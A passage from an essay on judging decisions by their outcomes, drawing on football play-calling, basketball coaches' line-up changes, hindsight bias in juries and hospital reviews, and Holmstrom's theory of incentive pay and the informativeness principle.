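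Anyone could have looked up the odds. Goldner (2015), in *There Was a 3.1% Chance of an Interception*, counted plays from the one-yard line since 2000. Teams scored on 53.9% of runs and 48.3% of passes, and defenders intercepted 3.1% of the passes. Duke puts the interception rate at about 2% and says defenders had intercepted none of the season's 66 passes from that distance. Bleacher Report's *Blame for Malcolm Butler's Interception Goes Well Beyond Seahawks' Play Call* also reports no interceptions, but out of 109 passes. Duke's 66 may be a mistake, because Goldner gives 66 as the number of passes that scored.

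Carroll also had to consider the clock, which keeps running after a failed run but stops after an incomplete pass. Seattle had only one timeout left. Goldner thought the team probably didn't have time for three runs, so it needed to pass on one of its first two attempts to be sure of getting a third attempt.

Duke concludes that Carroll made a good decision and was unlucky. He was certainly unlucky, but that doesn't make the decision good. Goldner thought the call was nowhere near the worst in history, but that Seattle probably should have run, which he estimated would have improved its chance of winning by about 5.6%. A critic could have made that case for running before anyone threw the ball.

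The critics could still learn something from the interception, because they couldn't see everything Carroll saw. According to *What went wrong on the Seahawks' final play?*, he explained that the Patriots had sent in their goal-line defenders, which made it a poor moment to run. He planned to use one attempt on a pass and then run on the other two. An interception may reveal whether the defenders expected a pass. Suppose there was a 20% chance that they did, and that defenders intercept 10% of the passes they expect and 1% of the others. The interception would then raise that chance to 71%.

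That would count against Carroll only if he could have known the play was predictable. Poor execution is another possible explanation. Goldner thought the call was better than its execution, and that a throw to the receiver's chest would have scored or at worst fallen incomplete.

### One card, three answers

One result can bear on whether a decision was good, whether the person who made it is skilled, and whether to make the same choice next time. A version of Baron and Hershey's card example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a classmate will draw two cards, putting the first one back, and wants them to be red. She can draw from an ordinary deck, which is half red, or from a mystery deck, whose mix of colors she doesn't know. If she thinks every proportion of red is equally likely, her first draw has a 50% chance of being red from either deck.

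The mystery deck is still the better place to start, because she can learn from it. If the first card is red, the chance of another red card from that deck rises to 67%, so she should stay. If it is black, the chance falls to 33%, and she should switch to the ordinary deck. On average she will draw

0.5 + (0.5 × 67%) + (0.5 × 50%) ≈ 1.08

red cards, compared with exactly 1 if she uses the ordinary deck twice. So if the first card is black, she was right to choose the mystery deck and is now right to abandon it. The card is no evidence about her ability, since no amount of skill could have told her the mixture.

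How much one result should change a policy depends on how much the evaluator already knows about the policy. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a success rate with a *beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b), whose average is a / (a + b). Each success adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. One failure turns it into Beta(1, 2), and the estimated rate falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

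Someone who starts from the uniform prior and sees 49 successes and 49 failures has a Beta(50, 50) distribution. Their estimate of the success rate is still 50%, but one more failure lowers it only to 50/101, or 49.5%.

Suppose a surgeon chooses a new operation, with an estimated success rate of 50%, over an established one that works 45% of the time and is otherwise the same. The new operation fails. If the estimate came from the uniform prior, the failure lowers it to 33%, below the established operation's 45%, so the next patient should have the established one. If the estimate came from Beta(50, 50), the next patient should still have the new one. In both cases the surgeon chose correctly for the first patient.

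Duke tells a story in which these questions have different answers. A chief executive told her that his worst decision of the year was firing his company's president. Two replacements had since failed, and sales were falling. But he had compared the company with its competitors, hired a coach for the president and considered dividing up the job. He also had reason to think he could find someone better. The other executives in the room agreed that the decision had been reasonable. Duke says he was resulting, and criticises him for letting the outcome change how he made later decisions.

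She seems right about the decision but too strict about what he could learn from its result. He had made a judgment about the supply of good candidates, and two failed replacements are evidence about that supply. If he had put the chance that a new president would do better at 70%, with a Beta(7, 3) prior, two failures should lower it to 7/12, or 58%. He could reasonably be slower to fire the next president while still believing he was right to fire this one.

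The interception on Carroll's pass play should hardly change any coach's policy. If Goldner's 3.1% interception rate comes from about 1,000 passes, one more interception raises it to 3.2%. One interception is also weak evidence about Carroll's ability, since even telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes about 149 results.

### Losing by one point

An evaluator shouldn't update on a result that adds nothing to what they already know. To check, they can name the fact the result is supposed to reveal and ask whether they already know it. Basketball coaches often fail this test. A coach who knows the team lost by one point has almost all the information the game can provide about its strength, and classing the game as a loss adds nothing to the margin.

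Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, modelled a coach who is unsure whether the current plan is the better of two. The team's winning margin varies, but it is higher on average under the better plan. A Bayesian coach judges the plan only by the margin. A biased coach also treats the win or loss as extra evidence, multiplying the odds that the current plan is better by a further factor after a win and dividing them by that factor after a loss.

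Suppose the better plan wins by three points on average and the worse one loses by three, with a standard deviation of 12 points. A coach who is 55% confident that the current plan is the better one loses by one point. The coach's confidence should fall to 54%, so the coach should keep the plan. But if the coach also divides the odds by 1.5 because the game was a loss, confidence falls to 44% and the coach switches plans.

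Lefgren, Platt and Price looked for this in real coaches, using more than 20,000 National Basketball Association games. They compared how often coaches changed the starting line-up for the next game after a narrow win and after a narrow loss. Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that coaches were 17% more likely to make a change after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after.

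BYU News' *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again* reports a larger gap, with coaches changing the line-up after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. It also reports an estimate, from the economists' model, that hasty changes cause each team about one extra loss per season.

The opposing team's free throws provide a second test. The shots are unguarded, so a coach has almost no influence over how many go in, and betting markets can't predict which team will be luckier with them. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change their starters. The effect is small, but it should be zero. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, the published basketball paper, reports that coaches also reacted to losses that everyone had expected.

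The 2011 version of the study covered 5,661 professional football games. Coaches adjusted their teams' passing rate more after a loss than after a win, even when the defence was to blame for the loss and passing had played no part. *Replication* (2023) found the same response to narrow losses in women's professional basketball, college basketball and professional football, though in some cases it had weakened over time.

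A line-up change doesn't prove that the coach's beliefs changed. Coaches lose their jobs for losing games, and one who expects the owner to judge by results might change the line-up to be seen doing something. But if BYU News is right about the extra loss, changing the line-up for that reason still hurts the team's record.

Reacting more strongly to failures than to successes can be reasonable. In *Updating Beliefs Based on Observed Performance*, Roach and Owens (2024) studied how football coaches decide what to do on fourth down, a team's last attempt to keep the ball. The coaches responded more to earlier failures in the same game than to earlier successes. If failures were much rarer than successes, a Bayesian would do the same, because a rare result changes an estimate more than a common one. The basketball study avoids this problem by comparing nearly identical results.

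### When only failures get reviewed

Suppose a hospital committee reviews only operations in which the patient died. In the earlier example, 96 of 1,000 patients died, and 24 of those deaths followed bad decisions to operate, so a quarter of the committee's files contain a bad decision. A member who has learned this from years of reviews opens a new file and sees that the patient died. Because death was three times as likely after a bad decision, the member triples the odds of a bad decision from 1:3 to 1:1 and concludes that there is a 50% chance the surgeon decided badly.

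The right answer is still 25%. The member has counted the death twice, because the 25% was already based only on patients who had died. Within the committee's files, the likelihood ratio of a death is 1, because every file records a death. The member could start from the 10% of all decisions that are bad and then account for the death, or start from 25% and make no further adjustment.

Jurors can make the same mistake. *Hindsight Evidence* separately discusses outcomes that the law requires in every case of a certain kind, such as the harm in a negligence suit. Only someone who has suffered harm can bring the suit, so a juror who estimates from earlier trials how often defendants are negligent has already taken the harm into account, and would count it twice by treating it as further evidence of negligence. Jurors can check for this by asking whether the cases used for the initial estimate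 all had the same outcome.

Reviewing only failures also makes it hard to learn what causes them. If the committee finds that surgeons skipped a second opinion in 60% of the fatal cases, it can't tell whether this helps explain the deaths until it reviews the operations that patients survived. If surgeons skipped a second opinion in 60% of those too, skipping it doesn't explain the deaths.

People select their own decisions for review in much the same way. Duke asks executives to describe their best and worst decisions of the past year, and so far every one has named their best and worst results. The bad decisions that turned out well never come up. Carroll's call would have escaped review too if Seattle had scored. Goldner thinks people would then have criticised the Patriots' coach, Bill Belichick, for not calling his timeouts.

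### What the run would have brought

A bad result counts against a decision only to the extent that the alternative offered something better. Many of Carroll's critics compared the interception with a touchdown by Lynch, but Lynch might not have scored. Behavioral Scientist's *Mad at Nate Silver About Election 2016?* reports that he had scored on only 45% of his runs from the one-yard line over five seasons, and on 20% that season.

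Carroll's plan to pass first should be compared with a different plan for all the remaining attempts, rather than with a single run. We can roughly estimate his plan's chance of a touchdown from Goldner's averages, leaving out fumbles and tackles of the quarterback. A pass scores 48.3% of the time and is intercepted 3.1% of the time. The other 48.6% of the time, Carroll would have had two runs left, with a 78.7% chance that at least one would score. His plan's chance of a touchdown was 0.483 + 0.486 × 0.787, or about 87%.

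| Plan | Chance of a touchdown |
|---|---|
| Run, then run | 79% |
| Pass, run, run | 87% |
| Run, pass, run | 88% |

Carroll's plan was much better than two runs, and less than two percentage points worse than running first and passing second. Goldner points out that after a failed first run, the Patriots would have been almost sure that a pass was coming. If that expectation had cut the pass's chance of scoring from 48% to about 40%, Carroll's plan would have been as good as running first and passing second.

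The comparison should use the odds the rejected option offered at the time, not how it would have turned out. Baron and Hershey's participants got this wrong when they thought less of a man for taking a sure $200 because the gamble he turned down would have paid off.

### Disasters that were already likely

An evaluator who is right to learn from a result may still learn too much from it. Writing down beforehand how confident one would be in the decision after a success and after a failure can help prevent this. As with the hospital board's estimates, the average of these two levels of confidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the evaluator's present confidence. An evaluator who plans to lose all confidence after a failure but gain none after a success has therefore made a mistake.

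The blogger Scott Alexander applies similar reasoning to public disasters in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024). He imagines someone who thinks the chance of a laboratory accident starting a pandemic in any decade is equally likely to be 33% or 10%, which makes the overall chance about 21%. Proof that COVID came from a laboratory should raise it to about 27.5%, and proof that it didn't should lower it to about 20%. Alexander argues that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too, so the origin of COVID matters much less to the policy than people suppose.

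He makes the same argument about the attacks of 11 September 2001. In his view, a government could have estimated beforehand that an enormous attack would happen about once in fifty years, and spent accordingly. When the attack came, the government could have kept to its plan.

Alexander thinks his own movement, effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, has overreacted in this way. After the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's best-known donors, people told effective altruists to call out deceptive chief executives early and to insist on strong boards. Then OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, and the lessons were not to accuse a chief executive without firm proof and to beware of boards that are too strong. Someone who learned as much as possible from each disaster would swing from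 one error to the other.

Alexander allows several exceptions. An event can reveal a flaw in the model behind the forecast, or the evaluator may have thought it nearly impossible. An event can also be useful without changing anyone's beliefs. He thinks that people in Hollywood knew about sexual abuse before the allegations against the producer Harvey Weinstein, but that the scandal showed those who wanted to act that others would join them.

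Alexander's small numbers depend partly on his choice of theories. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that a single event can change an estimate a great deal if the evaluator starts out unsure enough. Suppose the two theories put the chance of a laboratory pandemic at 50% and 1% per decade. The overall chance would start at about 25%, close to Alexander's figure, but one such pandemic would raise it to 49%. His argument works best for events such as mass shootings, which already have more than a hundred cases to count.

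Other commenters pointed out that one event can change the chance of the next. A successful attack may inspire imitators, or it may lead to locked cockpit doors and passengers who fight back. In either case, the earlier rate of attacks no longer applies, even if it was correct at the time.

A discovered case may also imply many undiscovered ones. In one commenter's example, a shop believes it loses $200 a day to theft because that is what its evening stock check shows. It then learns that a thief took $500 worth of goods that the check missed. The extra $500 matters less than the discovery that the check doesn't work, since the true losses could be far higher. Similarly, an evaluator who estimated the rate of some kind of misconduct at 10% based on an official count should ask whether a new scandal shows that the count misses cases.

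On FTX, a commenter asked Alexander how many billion-dollar frauds motivated by effective altruism he had expected per decade. Without a figure, nobody can say how much he should have learned from one. Another commenter suggested that the two disasters had a single lesson, that effective altruists aren't very good at dealing with institutions. This is fair, because although the disasters suggest opposite policies towards chief executives, both may be evidence about the ability of the people who handled them.

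Alexander hopes that if terrorists destroyed a city with a nuclear weapon, he would say that "we always knew that could happen" and change none of his beliefs. He would be entitled to say it because he estimated in advance that such an attack would happen once every century or two. But people with hindsight bias would say the same thing just as sincerely. Anyone who didn't record an estimate beforehand may be wrong to think they have nothing to learn from the disaster.

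## Should outcomes be hidden from evaluators who give them too much weight?

An informative outcome can still make an evaluator's judgments worse if the evaluator gives it too much weight. A court or hospital could prevent this by hiding the outcome, but the evaluator would then lose the information it provides.

Wittlin's example of 200 imaginary decisions, half of them bad, can show when hiding outcomes is worth the loss of evidence. A bad result is three times as likely after a bad decision as after a good one, so this likelihood ratio of 3 should raise the chance of a bad decision from 50% to 75%. A good result should lower it to 25%. Suppose an evaluator raises the likelihood ratio to the power *k*. If *k* is 1, the evaluator gives the outcome the right weight. If *k* is 2, the evaluator treats a ratio of 3 as 9, and puts the chance of a bad decision at 90% after a bad result and 10%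 after a good one.

One way to score these statements is to take the natural logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to the truth. A perfect score is 0, and confident mistakes cost a great deal. The evaluator with a k of 2 scores −0.105 when the result points the right way and −2.303 when it misleads. It points the right way 75% of the time, so the average score is

0.75 × (−0.105) + 0.25 × (−2.303) ≈ −0.65.

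An evaluator who never learns the result says 50% every time and scores ln 0.5, or −0.69.

| What the evaluator does | Stated chance of a bad decision after a bad result | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the result, weights it correctly (k = 1) | 75% | −0.56 |
| Sees the result, k = 2 | 90% | −0.65 |
| Never sees the result | 50% | −0.69 |
| Sees the result, k = 3 | 96% | −0.86 |

Evaluators who give the result double the correct weight lose about 70% of the benefit of knowing it, but they still do better than if they hadn't seen it. Hiding the result is better only when k, the weight they give it as a multiple of the correct weight, exceeds about 2.2. At that point, they would say more than 92% when the right answer is 75%. Evaluators who give the result too little weight (a k between 0 and 1) always do better if they see it.

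### Weak outcomes and strong ones

Hiding an outcome is easier to justify when the outcome is weak evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, hiding it is better once k exceeds about 2.0. With a ratio of 9, k has to exceed about 3.2, and the evaluator would have to be 99.9% sure when they should be 90% sure. The threshold also depends on the starting probability. The hospital board that began at 10% should have moved to 25% after a death. The board would judge better without knowing about the death if the news would push its estimate above 46%, which requires a k of only about 1.8.

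Research on belief updating suggests that k depends on the strength of the evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) found that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence, both in laboratory experiments and in sports betting and financial markets. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) describes a similar pattern in experiments where people infer how likely some state of the world is, though underreaction predominates overall. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) found that people underreact when they infer an underlying state but overreact when they revise forecasts. Deciding whether a past choice was bad is closer to inference. If evaluators behave like these participants, they probably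 give too little weight to strong evidence, such as a sponge left in a patient, and too much to weak evidence, such as a heart attack after surgery.

But k can't describe every error people make when judging decisions. In the dice and roulette experiments, outcomes changed people's judgments even though the likelihood ratio was 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. Those evaluators seem to add a separate bias. Suppose a bad result always doubles the evaluator's odds that the decision was bad, beyond what the evidence justifies, and a good result always halves them. With a true ratio of 3, the evaluator scores −0.60 and is still better off seeing the result. With a true ratio of 1.5, the score is −0.73, and the evaluator would do better without seeing it. For this kind of bias, the best policy is to hide outcomes that are weak evidence and reveal those that are strong evidence.

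### Verdicts

Jurors and disciplinary boards often have to give a yes-or-no verdict. Overconfidence then does harm only if it changes the verdict. Among the 200 decisions, an evaluator who condemns every decision that turned out badly is right 75% of the time whether k is 1 or 10. Without the results, the evaluator would be right only half the time.

The starting probability now matters much more. If it is 20%, a bad result should raise it to 43%, which is not enough to condemn the decision. An evaluator with a k of 2 would reach 69% and condemn it, so hiding the result would have led to a better verdict. If the starting probability is 40%, a bad result should raise it to 67%, which is enough to condemn the decision. If it is 5%, the same evaluator reaches only 32% and correctly acquits. With a k of 2, hiding a bad result improves the verdict only when the starting probability is between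 10% and 25%.

### How American judges decide

American federal judges make a similar comparison. Under Rule 401 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Lempert showed in *Modeling Relevance* that this amounts to a likelihood ratio other than 1. Relevant evidence is admissible unless another rule or law excludes it. Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice, misleading the jury or wasting time "substantially" outweighs its probative value (its power to prove something).

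Lempert's example shows how misjudging the ratio can mislead a jury. Suppose one in 500 people who commit assault is a heroin addict, compared with one in 1,000 people who don't. A defendant's addiction should then double the odds of guilt. If jurors think the second figure is one in 10,000, they will multiply the odds by 20. Starting from even odds, they would put the probability of guilt at 95% when it should be 67%. Their expected score would be −1.05, which is worse than it would have been without the evidence.

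The word "substantially" makes the rule favour admission, so a judge who thinks that jurors would be slightly more accurate without an outcome should still let them hear about it. The rule is also of little use when a judge decides the case alone, because the judge has to learn of the evidence to exclude it.

*Hindsight Evidence* adopts a more exact test from the law professor Dan Kahan, who would exclude evidence only if jurors would make more errors by overvaluing it than by not having it. Kahan concludes that if hindsight bias simply inflates the likelihood ratio, judges should exclude a plaintiff's outcome evidence when the rest of the case is weak and admit it when the case is close. The verdicts above follow this pattern, where the weak case starts at a probability of 20% and the close one at 40%. Wittlin adds that admitting the evidence may also be safe in a very weak case, such as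 the 5% one, because the bias may be too small to change the result.

### The case for telling the jury

Wittlin thinks courts should admit evidence of outcomes more often than they do. She accepts that jurors may overvalue it, but Rule 403 already requires judges to weigh that danger against what the evidence can prove.

She also thinks lawyers exaggerate the danger. A 1991 review of hindsight research estimated that at most 7% to 27% of people would decide an unfamiliar case differently because of the bias. When mock jurors mostly agreed beforehand, the outcome changed few minds. In one study, 92% sided with a man suing over a police search when they didn't know what the police had found or knew the police had found nothing. When the search had turned up incriminating evidence, 83% sided with him.

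Real trials may weaken the bias further. In another experiment, mock jurors judging an auditor showed almost no bias once they learned that a finding of negligence could lead to a heavy fine or expulsion from the profession. Defence lawyers can also describe how the same decision might have ended well.

Admitting an outcome can also bring out better evidence. A company that knows the jury will hear about its exploding oven has a reason to produce its test records if they help its case. It has less reason to do so if the judge excludes evidence of the explosion. The calculation with k leaves out this benefit because it treats the rest of the evidence as fixed.

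### The case for keeping it from them

The case for hiding outcomes from evaluators is based on the *ex ante* view, shared by Hastie and Viscusi, that a decision should be judged on the information available when it was made. To judge this way, a juror who knows about the accident has to imagine not knowing about it, and experiments suggest that this is hard.

In an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, a city had to decide whether to pay someone to watch a drawbridge through the winter, in case debris caught under it and flooded buildings upstream. The researchers encouraged participants to require the precaution only if the risk of flooding was above 10%. Of those deciding beforehand, 24% thought the precaution necessary. Of those who learned that a flood had damaged a bakery, 57% held the city liable. Lawyers' arguments and an instruction to avoid hindsight didn't significantly reduce the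 effect. A shift of this size can matter even more in a real jury, because the side with a majority on the first ballot usually wins.

Sanchirico objects that some of the shift may have been rational. The city had built the bridge and operated it for several months, so participants could reasonably suppose it knew more than they did about what might get stuck. The objection weakens the experiment as evidence of bias, but it doesn't show that a shift of 33 percentage points was right.

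Courts can partly blind jurors to the outcome by splitting a trial, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was at fault before hearing how badly the plaintiff was hurt. Zeisel and Callahan studied a federal court in Illinois that allowed this. Defendants won about a third of the ordinary trials that reached a verdict and more than half of the split ones. A study with simulated jurors found a similar difference. These results show that splitting a trial helps defendants, but nobody knows which verdicts were correct. The Illinois judges may also have split different kinds of cases from those they tried in the ordinary way. Jurors in a split trial can usually guess that someone was hurt, because there is a lawsuit.

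A rule can also exclude a whole category of evidence. Under Rule 407, if a manufacturer redesigns its oven after an explosion, the plaintiff can't use the redesign to prove that the old oven was defective or that the company was negligent. The judge may still admit it for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was feasible. A rule like this is predictable and reduces argument, but it also excludes evidence that jurors would have weighed well.

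### Removing too much

Hedden warns that blinding jurors to outcomes and training them out of hindsight "may be a step in the wrong direction". If hindsight often gives people a more accurate view of the earlier evidence, preventing it will often make them less accurate.

Sanchirico warns that researchers can overestimate the bias. Suppose evaluators multiply the odds by 9 after a bad result when they should multiply them by 3. A researcher who overlooks the rational part will attribute the whole increase to bias and recommend a correction that cancels it. The evaluators will then behave as if they had never seen the result, and their score will fall from −0.65 to −0.69, which is worse than if the bias had been left uncorrected.

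Sanchirico's other point is that the bias may make up for an adjustment people fail to make. Suppose jurors give an outcome only half the weight it deserves (a k of 0.5), so that a ratio of 3 counts as about 1.7, and an irrational urge to blame multiplies the odds by a further 1.7. They end up close to the right answer by accident. Removing the urge would lower their score from −0.56 to −0.59. Hiding the outcome would lower it to −0.69, because they would also lose the information from the outcome that they had used properly. So far this is only a possibility, since Sanchirico has no evidence that jurors' errors cancel out this closely.

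Hedden's warning applies more clearly to blinding than to one of the training methods he mentions, in which people think of reasons to have expected a different outcome. Wittlin argues that this method should help jurors use outcomes properly, because it makes them consider how often patients die after good decisions as well as after bad ones. In an experiment she cites, people didn't look for the equivalent of the death rate after good decisions, but they used it when someone gave it to them.

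The method has worked best when people had to write the alternatives down or estimate their probabilities, though making them think of too many can increase the bias. Spoken reminders have a mixed record. Stallard and Worthington had a defence lawyer warn mock jurors against becoming "Monday-morning quarterbacks", people who criticise a decision once they know the result. Among jurors who knew the outcome, 57% found a company's board negligent without the warning and 37% did with it, compared with 29% of jurors who didn't know the outcome. If the outcome deserved some weight, the right figure may have been above 29%, so the warning could have removed most of the bias or led jurors to give the outcome too little weight.

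### Judging the process first

An evaluator can also judge the decision before learning the outcome and revise the judgment afterwards. Members of a hospital board, for example, would first read the file as it stood before the operation. Each would write down the probability that the decision was bad, and how likely the patient was to die after a good decision and after a bad one. They would then learn what happened and revise their judgments.

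A member who had written 10%, 8% and 24% should move to 25% after a death. If the member says 50% instead, the notes show that they are treating the ratio of 24% to 8% as 9 rather than 3. They can still defend the higher figure by naming something the death revealed that they hadn't considered, such as a sign of heart failure in the scans. Without the notes, no one, including the member, could tell how much weight the member had given the death.

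The board would also need to review files of patients who survived. If it reviews only deaths, its members will know the outcome before they open a file.

Some evidence supports the first step. In Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, evaluators seemed to focus more on a worker's effort when they had to choose the punishment before the die roll. The split trials also show that people reach different verdicts when they judge the conduct first. But the jurors didn't later revise their verdicts on fault in light of the injury, so the trials can't show whether people revise well.

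Many of Baron and Hershey's students repeated their first rating when they saw the second version of a case, so a written judgment might restrain a board in the same way. It might also make members too reluctant to change their minds when the outcome is strong evidence, but as long as they revise their judgment part of the way, they should still do better than if they had never learned the outcome.

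## Should pay and blame follow outcomes that reveal nothing new?

Believing that someone decided badly is different from penalizing them for it. An employer may refuse a bonus to a worker whose project failed while certain that the worker did everything right. This can be sensible if the employer cannot see how hard people work. On a fixed wage, a worker who dislikes effort has no reason to make any, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Holmstrom worked out how an employer should set pay in this situation.

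### The cheapest contract that gets the work done

For example, a worker's utility, a number for how well off they are, might be the square root of their pay, minus 1 if they make an effort. Effort raises the chance that a project succeeds from 40% to 80%. The worker has another offer that would give them a utility of 4, so the employer has to match it.

If the employer could see effort, it would pay a flat 25 on condition that the worker made one, since √25 − 1 = 4. If it can see only the result, a flat 25 doesn't work, because the worker would slack and enjoy a utility of 5. The employer has to pay more for success than for failure. Let *S* be the square root of the pay for success and *F* the square root of the pay for failure. The job must be worth taking,

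0.8*S* + 0.2*F* − 1 = 4,

and effort must be at least as good for the worker as slacking,

0.8*S* + 0.2*F* − 1 ≥ 0.4*S* + 0.6*F*.

The second condition requires a gap of at least 2.5 between *S* and *F*. A larger gap would only add risk, so the cheapest contract has *S* = 5.5 and *F* = 3. It pays 30.25 for success and 9 for failure, or 0.8 × 30.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 26 on average. The extra 1 over the flat 25 compensates the worker for bearing risk.

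Everyone who accepts this contract makes the effort. (At these exact figures slacking is equally attractive, but a slightly larger gap in pay would make effort the better choice.) The employer knows this, so its prior odds that the worker slacked are zero. A failure is three times as likely after slacking as after effort, but three times zero is still zero. The employer therefore learns nothing about the worker from the failure, but must pay 9 anyway, because a worker who expected to be forgiven would have slacked.

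*Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (Stole 1993) points out that the employer will be tempted to relent. Once the worker has made the effort, but before anyone knows the result, the worker values the gamble at only 25 and the employer expects it to cost 26, so both would gain by replacing the contract with a fixed payment of 25.5. But a worker who expected this would slack and collect the 25.5. The contract therefore works only if the employer commits to imposing the risk even after the effort has been made, when it no longer serves any purpose.

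### Likelihood ratios without a prior

Holmstrom's general condition for the best contract is

G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ × fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a).

The symbols mean the following.

- *x* is what the project brings in, *s(x)* is the worker's pay, and *x − s(x)* is what the employer keeps.
- G′ and U′ are the marginal utilities of the employer and the worker, or how much each values a little more money.
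- *a* is the worker's effort, f(x, a) is the probability (or probability density) of *x* given that effort, and fₐ(x, a) is the rate at which it changes as effort increases.
- λ reflects the cost to the employer of making the job worth taking.
- μ reflects the cost of making the effort worthwhile.

If μ were zero, the right-hand side would be the same for every result, and pay would be set only to share risk between the two sides as well as possible. An employer who is indifferent to risk would then pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom proves that μ is positive, so pay should be higher for results that effort makes more likely and lower for results that it makes less likely.

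When the worker can only work or slack, Stole's version of the condition replaces the last fraction with 1 − L(x). Here L(x) is the probability of the result after slacking divided by its probability after effort, which is the likelihood ratio that an evaluator would use to judge the worker. It is 0.5 for success and 3 for failure. With an employer who is indifferent to risk, the left-hand side comes to twice the square root of the pay. The condition then holds with λ = 10 and μ = 2:

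- for success, 2 × 5.5 = 10 + 2 × (1 − 0.5)
- for failure, 2 × 3 = 10 + 2 × (1 − 3).

A Bayesian evaluator multiplies the likelihood ratio by the prior odds, but the formula for pay doesn't include the prior, so pay can depend on a result that changes nobody's mind. Holmstrom says the fraction in that formula measures how strongly one is "inclined to infer" that the worker slacked. He admits in a footnote that this isn't quite accurate, because the employer already knows what a rational worker will do, but he thinks it matches how people reason in practice.

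### Which signals should affect pay?

Employers often have other information, such as a supervisor's report. Holmstrom's answer, now known as the informativeness principle, is that a signal *y* can improve the contract if and only if it adds information about effort to what the result already provides. It adds nothing when

f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a),

because effort then affects only the part of the formula that doesn't contain *y*. In other words, the result screens off the signal as evidence of effort.

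Even very poor evidence passes this test. For example, a supervisor might report that 50% of hard workers and 60% of slackers looked idle. If the report is related to the outcome only through effort, the employer can use it to reduce the average cost from 26 to 25.93, by paying 13.72 for a failure if the worker looked busy and 6.72 if the worker looked idle. Holmstrom's result doesn't account for the cost of collecting the report, which could easily be more than 0.07.

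A coin toss fails the test. If the employer tossed a coin after each failure and paid either 4 or 16, the worker's average utility would be the same as with a guaranteed payment of 9. The average payment after a failure would rise from 9 to 10, but the worker would have no more reason to make an effort.

The employer is already sure that the worker made an effort, so neither the failure nor the coin gives the employer new information about it. But slacking would have made the failure more likely, while it could not have affected the coin. Pay should follow outcomes that would have been evidence about the worker's effort if the employer had doubted it.

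### Executives paid for luck

All the differences in pay under the 26 contract come from luck, because everybody works equally hard. The employer accepts this because it cannot see the luck. When it can, it should take luck into account in setting pay. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman whose machine breaks down should receive more if the fault was in a part outside his control.

Suppose the market is good half the time. In a good market, projects succeed 95% of the time with effort and 55% without it. In a bad market, the figures are 65% and 25%, so the averages are still 80% and 40%. An employer who takes the market into account can reduce the average cost from 26 to about 25.5 by paying about 20 for a failure in a bad market but only about 1 for a failure in a good one, where hard workers rarely fail. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, in *How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts?*,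 likewise conclude that the threshold for paying a manager should be lower when the whole industry is doing badly.

In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) tested whether American companies adjust chief executives' pay to exclude luck. They measured luck by changes in performance that chief executives could not control, such as those caused by oil prices. Pay rose as much for a dollar of performance due to luck as for a dollar of performance in general. Better-governed companies paid less for luck, which Bertrand and Mullainathan took as a sign that some chief executives had gained control over their own pay.

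In *The Generalized Informativeness Principle*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) write that the failure to filter luck out of executive pay was a leading argument in a 2004 book by Bebchuk and Fried, which criticised such pay as inefficient. Pay that rises with luck may still be efficient, though, because a boom may also raise what rival companies would offer the same executive. Boards also seem to distinguish between some sources of a rising share price. In *Assessing the efficiency of compensation contracts a parsimonious approach*, Zhang found that chief executives' annual pay was 74% more sensitive to stock returns on days with information events, such as accounting news, than to returns on ordinary days.

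### Informative signals that have no value

The informativeness principle assumes that the employer can adjust pay freely. *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that an informative signal can be worthless when pay has a floor or a ceiling.

In the original example, suppose an investigator can sort the failures into careless and ordinary ones. After effort, 5% of projects end in a careless failure and 15% in an ordinary one. After slacking, 40% end in a careless failure and 20% in an ordinary one. An employer free to use this information would pay about 6 for a careless failure and 24 for an ordinary one, and the average cost would fall from 26 to about 25.4. But if the law requires a minimum payment of 9, the employer can't cut pay for careless failures. Raising pay for ordinary failures would weaken the incentive to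 work, because they too are more common after slacking. The employer then saves nothing by using the investigator's findings, even though they are strong evidence about effort.

Chaigneau and colleagues think this explains why executives' contracts rarely depend on how much creditors recover in a bankruptcy. The chief executive has usually lost the job by then, and the company can't punish them further. For the same reason, they argue that letting luck affect pay may be harmless when results are extremely good or bad, but is inefficient in between.

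A signal may also be informative about the wrong temptation. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, describe a manager who could shirk or could spend the company's money on a far-fetched pet project. Records of the manager's hours in the office would reveal shirking, but they are useless if the pet project is the real temptation, because the manager would work full days on it. Even a signal that bears on every temptation can be worthless if using it to weaken one strengthens another by exactly the same amount, though Chaigneau and colleagues prove that this almost never happens.

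An employer can't use the informativeness principle to choose between two unrelated performance measures, because it only compares having a signal with not having it. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, compares measures by the range of incentives an employer could create with each. If payments must stay between a fixed minimum and maximum, and one measure allows every incentive that the other does, it never costs the employer more.

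### Workers who can fine-tune their results

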